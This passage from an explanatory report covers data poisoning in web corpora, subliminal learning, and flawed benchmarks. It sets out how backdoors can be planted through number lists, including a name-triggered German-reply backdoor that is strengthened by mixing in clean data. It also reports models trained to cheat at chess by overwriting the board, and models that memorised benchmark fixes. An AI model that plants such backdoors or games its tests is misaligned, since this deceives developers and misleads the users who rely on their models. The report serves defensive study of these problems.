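Some of this material has already entered public archives. Zhang and colleagues searched the six Common Crawl archives from January to June 2026 for eight websites that Reddit users had named as serving generated pages. They found 564 distinct documents from three of the sites: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three sites. A separate search of two websites run by Iocaine's developer found another 4,353 documents.

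The researchers checked each archived copy against the hash that Common Crawl had recorded for it, and the copies were intact. All ten archived pieces of Poison Fountain code also passed the StarCoder2 filters. A developer who verified the hashes and then ran the filters would have kept all ten, even though both checks worked correctly.

Hashes can't easily serve as a blacklist here either, because Poison Fountain generates a new response to every request. Its 14 captures were all different documents, so the hash of one doesn't help find another.

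FineWeb contains at least one page from the Nepenthes maze. Zhang and colleagues searched two of FineWeb's crawls, which together contributed more than 443 million documents. The page is nonsense, with one sentence mentioning the Red Sox, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas, but FineWeb's language filter correctly identified it as English with 98.5% confidence. FineWeb's data stops in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so Poison Fountain's absence from the dataset doesn't show how well the filters would have worked against it.

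One page in 443 million is far below any level at which researchers have seen an effect. The 14 Poison Fountain documents also contain assorted errors, whereas a backdoor depends on many examples of the same trigger. Zhang and colleagues showed that deliberate poison can get into a corpus, but they trained no models on this material, so their study is not evidence that the poison has harmed a model.

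### From presence to harm

Graf and colleagues did train models, to find out whether planted comments would change what a model prefers. Their poison favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models of five sizes, fine-tuned each one on clean conversations to make it more like an assistant, and tested it before and after. When poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the poisoned models chose the favoured company more often than clean models did, by these amounts:

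| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 percentage points | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the effect was about the same in models of every size, but fine-tuning removed more of it from the larger ones. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest kept less than 15%. Today's commercial models are far larger and go through much more extensive later training, which might suggest that the problem will resolve without a dedicated fix.

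However, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a different kind of poison. A hidden behaviour planted in the original training data survived clean later training and became stronger as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, while benchmark scores stayed almost the same. The trends may differ because ordinary conversations give a model many chances to unlearn a general bias towards one company, but may never include the trigger that activates a backdoor. Both studies used models far smaller than the largest commercial ones, so it would be unwise to rely on either trend continuing.

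Influencing opinions through comments would also take far more than 250 documents. The lowest level Graf and colleagues tested was 0.001% of training tokens. For their largest model, which trained on about 52 billion tokens, that is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length they used. Comments at that level produced a shift of 11.2 percentage points before fine-tuning and 2.3 after. By the HalfLife estimate, an attacker would have to attempt nearly 8 million pages to get that many comments through.

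Bad text that nobody aimed at a model seems to do even less harm. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026) reports that, given enough training, models trained on a whole unfiltered pool of web data beat models trained on every filtered version of it. One standard set of filters had kept only 13% of the data. Ordinary junk apparently does little lasting harm, and some of the pages that filters discard are useful.

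It is hard to infer much from a list of bad documents in a corpus, because thousands of pages of nonsense may have no measurable effect, while 250 documents with a shared trigger can plant a backdoor. The number of bad pages matters less than whether someone designed them to work together, which a filter that scores one page at a time cannot detect.

### What "curated" certifies

When a dataset's documentation describes it as curated, someone usually did choose the sources, run the filters and remove the duplicates. For a typical web corpus, a reader can reasonably conclude that the documents are mostly in the stated language, look like normal prose or code, and resemble the examples the curators used to train their classifier. If the documentation includes hashes, the reader can also confirm that their copy matches the curators' release. The Nepenthes page in FineWeb meets all of these conditions.

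The label "high quality" would be more informative if curators stated which property each filter measures and published the results of a factual audit. The audit needn't be large. Zhang and colleagues chose their sample of 322 to estimate the defect rate to within about five percentage points, and the same method would work on a corpus of any size. A curator could report that, say, 4% of the sampled documents contained a serious factual error.

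A random audit would still be almost useless against a targeted attack. If a crawl of 2.16 billion pages contained 250 poisoned ones, a sample of 322 would have about a one in 27,000 chance of including any of them. Even if the sample did include one, the auditors might not recognise it, because a document that plants a backdoor may contain no false statement.

Information about sources is more promising because curators can act on it without judging each page. Graf and colleagues suggest that text extractors separate comments from the main article, so that developers can drop the comments or filter them more strictly. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as a higher risk. Zhang and colleagues recommend watching the forums where people announce poisoning tools, because users had publicly named all three sites whose output the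 researchers found in the six 2026 archives. A curator who had read those posts could have excluded the sites by address without detecting any errors in their pages.

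## Fine-tuning data that looks clean when inspected

A fine-tuning dataset may hold only a few thousand examples, so a careful team can check every one, which nobody can do with a whole web crawl. Checking would probably have worked in the bank's case, because each invented call contained bad advice that a reviewer could recognise. But reading the examples doesn't help when none of them contains anything bad. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly changed how models behave by training them on such data, including plain lists of numbers.

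### A preference for cats, passed on in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. It appears in distillation, the common practice of training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

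1. They told the teacher, in a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), that it loved cats.
2. They had it continue short lists of three-digit numbers, threw out every answer that contained anything else, and kept 10,000.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on those lists, leaving out the instruction about cats.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

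Before this training, the model mentioned cats in 9.5% of its answers. Afterwards, the figure was 39.0%.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had another AI model screen the lists of numbers for any possible link to cats, such as a 9 (for nine lives) or the character codes that spell "cat". Few human reviewers would be that thorough, yet the student models still acquired the preference for cats.

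In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher model could pass on cheating through lists of numbers, and included a control for the effect of training on any numbers. They altered a teacher so that it cheated at computer chess, for example by overwriting the board, and trained students on its number lists. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before training. Students trained on lists from unaltered or randomly altered teachers tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

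### What a reviewer can't see in a single list

Blank and colleagues offer an explanation based on activations, the internal values that a model computes as it processes text. The instruction about cats shifts these values by a roughly constant amount:

v = average of (activations with the cat prompt − activations with a neutral prompt)

The shift makes the model talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it chooses, in ways specific to that model. Filtering removes the talk of cats but leaves the changes in the numbers. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers learns a similar shift, so it also talks about cats. When Blank and colleagues undid the learned shift, more than half of the effect disappeared, so the shift explains much of the effect but not all of it.

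The signal may sit in the rare positions where teachers with different traits would have picked different numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier researchers traced it there and found that hiding those positions from the student mostly stopped the transfer.

The teacher's preference may also lie in how often each number occurs. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number in a set of lists with a random draw, matching only how often the biased teacher had begun an answer with each number. These artificial lists kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia, a family of small open models, but only 5–36% in OLMo, another open family. Cloud and colleagues had earlier found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across all its answers sharply weakened the effect in a small OpenAI model, so the order of the numbers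 seems to matter more in some models than in others. Where frequencies carry the preference, a reviewer would have to compare thousands of lists with an unbiased model's output to notice anything.

### How much depends on a shared base model

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues similarly found that skill at counting letters passed from a Qwen teacher to a Qwen student, but not to a student built on a different model, Nemotron. They trained the Qwen teacher to count letters and then had it answer unrelated questions. Training on those answers raised the Qwen student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. The Nemotron student reached 9.5% after training on a Qwen teacher's answers, against 9.3% for its control.

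If this rule held strictly, a company could protect itself by never training on the output of a relative of its own model. Tang and colleagues found that it doesn't quite hold. They trained thousands of students on number lists and counted the runs in which a student's preference for the chosen animal exceeded that of every control:

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
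|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language. Using an unrelated base model therefore looks like a good but imperfect precaution against traits passed on through number lists. It may protect less well when the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word, where Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs that shared a model. It may also protect less well when the training data is ordinary prose. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports, with some caveats, passing on positive sentiment about the UK, Stalin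 and Ronald Reagan between model families through normal-looking text.

### The dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues accept that the effect exists but attribute it to LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

B and A are two thin tables of numbers, α sets the size of the addition, and r, the rank, sets how thin the tables are. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 16,000. Nief and colleagues varied the rank and kept the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the number of examples the same. The results below give the share of answers that mentioned the teacher's animal:

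| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 29.3% |

As rank increased, the effect grew and then shrank, and it disappeared under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues, a separate group, also found no effect under full fine-tuning in three models.

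The effect also depended on the system prompt. The student that mentioned cats in 39.0% of its answers did so in only 2.6% when Nief and colleagues tested it with an empty system prompt instead of the one from its training. They reasonably take this as a sign of fragility, but it also means that a tester who used a different prompt would pass a model that still had the preference.

Their account leaves some earlier results unexplained. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most consistently in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method, so Nief and colleagues could not examine those cases. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in small neural networks after a single step of plain training, which Blank and colleagues acknowledge doesn't fit the pattern they see in language models.

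Later experiments also count against the title. Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model with full fine-tuning. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues did the same in Gemma, an open Google model, although the trait faded with further training in most of these runs. They also produced the effect at every LoRA rank they tried, from 1 to 64. The settings may explain some of the disagreement. Nief and colleagues used one learning rate and 10,000 examples throughout, and full fine-tuning may need different values because it adjusts far more weights than LoRA. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples.

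So the effect doesn't require LoRA, and calling it an "artifact" is an overstatement. But the effect is fragile, and the groups still disagree about which training algorithms can produce it. Even if it occurred only under LoRA, a company like the bank would still have reason to worry, because LoRA is common in the fine-tuning services that companies buy.

### From a preference to a backdoor

Dubiński and colleagues also tried to pass on a backdoor. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then had it write number lists, which contained neither names nor French. Student models trained on these lists replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names.

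Those students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for each number, but someone who downloads a dataset normally gets only the numbers. With numbers alone, the experiment took 4.5 million lists, and the rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. That is a lot of data for an unreliable backdoor. Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data was a much more efficient way to create one.

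Researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists in reply to requests from a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German, whether or not the questions mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the instruction about German. A student trained on both sets answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everybody else in English.

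Extra training doesn't explain the change, because a student that trained for just as long on the 5,000 lists alone still gave no German answers. More poisoned lists wouldn't have had the same effect either. Twenty times as many, with no clean ones, produced at most 4.0% German answers. When Clarke and colleagues held the total at 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the lists poisoned, and fell to zero when all of them were. This backdoor depended on the amount of clean data, whereas Souly and colleagues' result with 250 documents had suggested that the amount makes little difference to a backdoor.

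The effect isn't confined to number lists, or even to language models:

| Poisoned data | Behaviour tested | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists for Michael from the German teacher | Answering Michael in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names, given to Michael | Answering Michael like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on graded tasks, under a prompt that asks for it | Misaligned answers (roughly, harmful ones) under that prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |
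| Images of digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Reading other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The clean data in each case was the same kind of material without the trigger: current bird names for other users, honest answers under an ordinary prompt, and correctly labelled digits with no patch. Clarke and colleagues found that the AI judge scoring the bird-name answers was lenient, so the 71.9% may be somewhat high.

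### Why clean examples can strengthen poisoned ones

Every poisoned list combines a request for numbers with the name Michael, so these lists alone don't show which of the two features goes with German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that training favours the request because it is the larger feature and using it takes a smaller change to the student model. An ordinary conversation with Michael contains no request for numbers, so the student answers in English. The clean lists contain the same request without the German influence, so adding them to the training data makes the name a better predictor of German than the request.

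They express this as a regression model, a formula that divides the credit for an outcome among several features:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

L is the fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows when Michael asks an ordinary question. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are nₚ and n꜀, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c stand for the student's tendency to stay as it was. They act like a extra examples of the request alone and c extra examples of the name alone, none of which show the trait. Clarke and colleagues set a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned lists:

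No clean lists: L = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03

100,000 clean lists, q = 1: L = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76

The clean lists shrink the last term from 30 to almost nothing. Adding poisoned lists can shrink only the 0.3 term, so L would still be about 0.03 with 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones. Unrelated clean data (q = 0) would also leave L at 0.03.

In the experiments, the effect weakened or vanished under much the same conditions:

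- **No trigger.** When the researchers removed the names from every example, German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried.
- **Clean data of another kind.** General instructions in place of the clean number lists gave 0%. When the researchers swapped out only half of the lists, German answers dropped from 33.6% to 28.4% with one set of instruction answers and to 10.4% with another.
- **Too little poison.** With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen needed about 500 poisoned ones.
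- **Extreme dilution.** Adding clean data became counterproductive once the average training step included less than one poisoned example.

The formula doesn't cover extreme dilution, and it can't explain why Gemma learned the German habit from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. Clarke and colleagues present it as a simplified hypothesis, and it is probably best read as an aid to intuition.

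### Small models and artificial tasks

Apart from the OpenAI models in the original work, these experiments used fairly small systems. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned language models of four and eight billion parameters and a tiny digit classifier. Most of Tang and colleagues' detailed work used models with 160 million parameters, and the largest model in *Beyond Owls* has 35 billion. The researchers chose favourite animals, German and lists of numbers, which no company would use to build a mortgage chatbot, because they are easy to measure.

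Commercial training sets are larger and more varied. Dubiński and colleagues think this could strengthen the transfer, but they didn't test it and don't claim to know how much it matters in practice. Clarke and colleagues have not tested the original training of a language model, or full fine-tuning of a larger one. Careful inspection can fail in these ways, but nobody yet knows how often it does outside a laboratory.

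### What a description of the contents leaves out

Suppose the bank's contractor had used a language model to write practice transcripts, a sensible way to protect customers' private details. Every field in the dataset's log entry could be correct, and a reviewer could read every transcript and agree with the description. But the entry might still omit which model wrote the transcripts and what instructions it had. The reviewer could not learn this from the transcripts, because the training examples don't include the model's system prompt.

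A more useful record would name the generating model and its base model, include the system prompt and describe any further training. The bank could then at least check whether the generator was related to its own chatbot. The record should also cover models that only graded. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trait can pass to a student through the scores that a judge model gives it during training, though only in some of the settings it tested.

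Naming the generator helps only if somebody can find out what is wrong with it, and the contractor may not know. Testing the generator directly only partly solves this, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar measured preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how their own training documents had expressed the preference. Examining the student may be more reliable. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify acquired traits from the weights that LoRA adds, without access to the training data. It also cites a method that recovers a teacher's trait from a dataset as a whole, and neither method depends on finding a suspicious row.

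### Two approved datasets and an untested mixture

Suppose two careful teams had each vetted one of the files in the German experiment. One team trains a trial model on the 5,000 lists for Michael, asks it questions and gets no German. The other does the same with the 100,000 clean lists. Both teams approve their files, and the log accurately records both approvals. A colleague then merges the files for the final training run, and the resulting model has a backdoor.

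An approval that covers this risk has to apply to the mixture, identified by its own hash, and be based on tests of a model trained on that mixture. It should lapse when anyone adds or removes a file, even a harmless one. Approvals would therefore take more work and be harder to reuse. Ten approved datasets can form 1,023 combinations, so a team can't test them all in advance and would have to test the one it plans to use. The team could still miss the backdoor, because a tester who never typed "Michael" would have seen no German.

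Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising anything that marks where an example came from, such as a supplier's template or a tag naming the model that wrote it, before mixing data from different sources. They haven't tested this, but it fits their finding that the backdoor disappeared when they removed the names. But investigators need those marks to trace a bad example to its supplier. Keeping the marks in a separate file, linked to each example by an identifier that never enters the training text, would let investigators trace examples without giving the model a trigger to learn.

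## Test scores that miss poisoning or rest on wrong answers

The bank approved its chatbot for release after it scored well on ordinary mortgage questions. The score was accurate, but none of the questions were about the broker. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a method for marking the answers, and people often treat a high score as evidence that a model is sound. This assumes that the questions cover whatever might be wrong with the model and that the marking is correct. Medical researchers have shown how the assumption about coverage can fail. In 2026, audits of coding and mathematics benchmarks found that the marking was wrong far more often than most users had thought.

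### Medical misinformation that exams didn't detect

For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write 50,000 false medical articles for less than $100. They poisoned The Pile, a well-known public corpus, by replacing a small part of it with these articles. They then trained models on it from scratch and gave them standard medical exams.

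Their smaller models had 1.3 billion parameters, and 0.5% or 1% of their training data was false. The larger ones had 4 billion parameters and trained on 104.7 billion tokens, with poison making up as little as 0.001%. The articles averaged 600 tokens, so that share is not many articles:

104.7 billion × 0.00001 ≈ 1.05 million tokens

1.05 million ÷ 600 ≈ 1,750 articles

To measure harm, the researchers gave each model a few opening words, such as a medical term followed by "risks", and let it continue. They then read hundreds of passages from poisoned and clean models. The smallest share of poison that significantly increased harmful output was 0.001%. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that more than 7% of answers were harmful at that level. Clean models of this size also get medical facts wrong, so the poison probably accounts for only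 part of the 7%.

On five medical benchmarks, the poisoned models scored about the same as the clean ones. One likely reason is that few of the questions concerned the poisoned terms. One of the benchmarks, MedMCQA, covers more than 2,000 healthcare topics. The benchmarks also ask a model to choose from a short list of answers, whereas the harm appeared in free text, so a model could choose the right answer about a vaccine and still write a false paragraph about it.

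The result may be less striking than it sounds, because the models were small and weren't trained to follow instructions. They probably did little better than guessing on many exam questions, and poisoning can't lower such scores much. But *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* had already reported a similar result without poisoned training data. It describes inserting false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, after which the model still performed as well on other biomedical tasks.

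### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues tried three common ways to make a poisoned model safer. They told it to follow evidence-based medicine, supplied it with relevant research abstracts, and fine-tuned it on 16,407 medical question-and-answer pairs. None significantly reduced harmful output, although a model trained to follow instructions might have responded better to the first two.

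They had more success with checking what the model wrote. Their check uses a knowledge graph, a large collection of facts in the form "thing, relation, thing", and works in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reduces a passage to short statements of that form, such as "aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke".
2. A smaller model finds the nearest matching terms in the graph, so that "lung cancer" matches "lung carcinoma".
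3. The check accepts a statement if the graph contains it and flags it otherwise. For a negative statement, such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", it reverses the verdict.

The graph they used, BIOS, held 416,302 statements about 21,706 medical concepts. The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Its overall accuracy was 78.1%. Working backwards from those three figures gives roughly this result for every 1,000 passages:

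| Passages | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 715 harmful | 657 | 58 |
| 285 harmless | 161 | 124 |

The check therefore flagged more than half of the harmless passages. This had little effect on its overall results because about seven in ten test passages were harmful. If only 7% of a model's answers were harmful, the same error rates would produce about 64 correct alarms and 525 false ones per 1,000 answers, so a hospital would have to review about nine alarms to find one harmful answer.

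The check also assumes that the graph is correct and complete. Software compiled that graph, BIOS, from published medical papers. The check therefore treats true statements that the software missed as false, and it would accept false ones taken from a bad paper. The researchers also tried UMLS, a collection of medical vocabularies from the US National Institutes of Health. With UMLS, the check caught more of the harmful passages (94.5%) but recognised only about 11% of the true, harmless statements. UMLS has so few links between concepts that it doesn't connect appendicitis with appendectomy.

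Even a perfect graph would miss some bad advice, because a statement can be true in general and wrong for a particular patient. A graph might correctly list ibuprofen as a treatment for pain, but *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that manipulated models recommended it to patients with kidney disease.

### A 6.5-point drop in "similar" scores

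Yang and colleagues worked with much stronger models than Alber and colleagues did. They took 1,200 hospital discharge notes and produced both normal and harmful advice for each one. They used 1,000 of the notes for fine-tuning and kept the other 200 for testing. GPT-4o changed drastically when they fine-tuned it on the harmful advice:

| Advice from GPT-4o on the test notes | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
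|---|---|---|
| Recommends a Covid-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Recommends a dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Recommends an MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |

This poison had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked the model about vaccination for a few dozen patients would have noticed. The researchers then gave the models three standard medical exams. Each cell below shows the clean model's score followed by the poisoned model's, in per cent:

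| Fine-tuning task | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 81.9 → 78.9 | 73.6 → 69.9 | 64.3 → 62.3 |
| Drugs | 80.8 → 80.2 | 73.1 → 71.7 | 67.7 → 61.2 |
| Diagnostic tests | 80.2 → 81.5 | 72.4 → 72.7 | 61.6 → 64.3 |

Yang and colleagues describe the poisoned and clean models' performance as similar. For most of the table that is fair, but in the drug task, the PubMedQA score fell by 6.5 points. The two scores have standard errors of 1.46 and 1.52 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of about:

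√(1.46² + 1.52²) ≈ 2.1 points

The drop is about three times its standard error, and the vaccination model's drop on MedMCQA is nearly four times its standard error. Luck in the choice of questions would rarely produce drops this large, even across nine comparisons.

A hospital still couldn't have used the PubMedQA drop to detect the poison. The three clean models scored between 61.6% and 67.7% on that exam, a spread almost as large as the drop. The standard errors account for the choice of questions but not for variation between fine-tuning runs. The model that learned to order unnecessary tests scored higher than its clean counterpart on all three exams. The vaccination model's 69.9% on MedMCQA stands out because all three clean models scored above 72%, but a hospital would notice this only if it had clean versions of the same model for comparison.

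Two of the nine results are less close than "similar" implies, but the researchers' practical warning is right. Having another model, GPT-4, judge the answers didn't help either. Its accuracy at telling malicious answers from clean ones was below 1%, worse than guessing, which suggests that it accepted nearly every malicious answer as clean.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, which proposes a framework for managing such models in clinics, concludes that benchmark results can't be the main evidence of safety. It recommends testing for planted misinformation and comparing outputs with biomedical databases. These checks would cover harms a tester can anticipate, but they could miss a backdoor.

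### Coding tests that rejected correct code

A score can also mislead without an attack. SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard measure of AI coding ability. In each task, a model receives a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and must write a fix. The fix counts as correct only if it passes all the hidden tests, which come from the project itself.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) accurately described the benchmark as "human-validated". Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version, with three checking each task, and OpenAI kept 500.

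In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
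|---|---|---|
| Tests require a detail that the task doesn't mention | 35.5% | Tests for a fix to pylint, a code checker, import a function named `get_annotation`. A correct fix that doesn't use that name fails. |
| Tests check for extra behaviour | 18.8% | A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug, but its tests cover three. |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The total could be higher, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. The audit chose tasks that o3 often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct code but would miss many that accept wrong code, because o3 would have passed those.

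As OpenAI later explained, developers write tests to check one particular change, and they already know what that change is called and how it works. The project's tests may have been sound for that purpose, but they became unfair when used to mark other people's solutions to the same problem.

### Models that remembered the original fix

The same audit found that models had been trained on some of the tasks and solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, required a new setting called `edit_only` that the task didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1.

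OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. GPT-5 had the solutions, so another model checked that its questions didn't reveal too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from some of the tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. OpenAI published examples but no count, so it is hard to tell how much memorization raised any model's score.

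Memorizing the original fix helps most on tasks with faulty tests. If a test requires a name that the task doesn't state, a model that has memorized the original fix will pass, but one that works out its own will probably fail. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training.

These errors affect safety assessments as well as marketing. OpenAI had introduced the benchmark partly to track whether its models could act autonomously, one of the risks in its Preparedness Framework. Faulty tests can make a model look less capable than it is, and underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it. Memorised fixes inflate the score, and the score alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

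### Conflicting estimates of the error rate

Eight months before the audit, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that only 5–10% of the tasks were faulty. Writing for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, they found 85 tasks that none of the top five systems could solve, examined 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 suggested that about 6% of the benchmark was invalid, and including tasks that only one or two systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

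OpenAI's 16.4% is well above that range, even though it counts only the faults in the tasks OpenAI audited. This is partly because OpenAI's reviewers found faults in 59.4% of the hard tasks they examined, compared with 35% for Brand and Denain, who say they were deliberately strict. OpenAI used more reviewers and studied 64 attempts per task, which probably made unfair tests easier to spot. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives the earlier estimate of 5–10%.

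METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports an even lower figure, with the tests wrongly rejecting valid fixes in 1 of 27 tasks. To get this figure, METR, which evaluates AI models, asked project maintainers to review a small set of AI-written fixes that had failed the tests.

The METR and OpenAI findings can be reconciled because they cover different models and tasks. METR studied models going back to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and weaker models fail many tasks because their code is wrong. OpenAI chose tasks that a fairly strong model kept failing. As models improve, they solve more of the sound tasks but keep failing the faulty ones. A model that scores 50% fails 250 tasks, so 82 faulty tasks could explain at most a third of its failures. At 80.9%, the best score when OpenAI did its audit, a model fails only about 95 tasks, and the faulty ones could explain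 most of them. An error rate that is tolerable when testing weak models can therefore make the same benchmark nearly useless for strong ones.

### How a few wrong checks can reverse a ranking

Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 500 tasks (6%) have tests that require an unstated detail. Model A is the better programmer, but Model B saw more of the original fixes in training:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
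| Fair tasks solved, out of 470 | 437 | 428 |
| Faulty tasks solved correctly, out of 30 | 28 | 27 |
| Faulty tasks that the tests accept | 3 | 15 |
| Published score | 440 ÷ 500 = 88.0% | 443 ÷ 500 = 88.6% |
| Score with correct marking | 465 ÷ 500 = 93.0% | 455 ÷ 500 = 91.0% |

Model B takes first place, although A solves ten more tasks. In general, the order reverses when:

e × d > (1 − e) × g

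Here e is the share of faulty tasks, d is B's lead on the faulty tasks, and g is A's lead on the fair ones. In the example, 0.06 × 0.40 = 0.024, which is more than 0.94 × 0.019 ≈ 0.018.

Faulty tasks would be less likely to misrank two weaker models if their scores were further apart. On a 500-task benchmark with 30 faulty tasks, if model A solved 60% of the 470 fair tasks and model B solved 40%, A would lead by 94 tasks, and the faulty ones could not close the gap. Leading models are often only one or two percentage points apart, which is five or ten tasks, so 30 faulty tasks could change their order.

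Two models' ranking also stays the same if the faulty tasks lower both scores equally. That seems to have happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After further review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put the figure at 42%. Of the original 350 problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. According to Digital Applied (2026), every model's score rose but the rankings stayed broadly the same. Someone using the old scores to judge how much mathematics AI could do would therefore have underestimated it.

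Scores with the same benchmark name may cover different questions. Epoch AI runs 484 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its systems. It notes that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI expects its omissions to change scores by about 0.1 points, but the difference could be as large as 3.2 points, enough to reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

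### The replacement had the same fault

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that advice about five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Engineers working in parallel, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

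The published scores had contained a clue. If 27.4% of the tasks were broken, only 72.6% were sound, yet the best models were passing 80.3%, so they must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some of those probably had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, a fault that the agents found in 4.1% of all tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. Lax tests don't explain the whole difference on either count, so the models had probably also met some unstated requirements, by guessing well or by remembering the original code.

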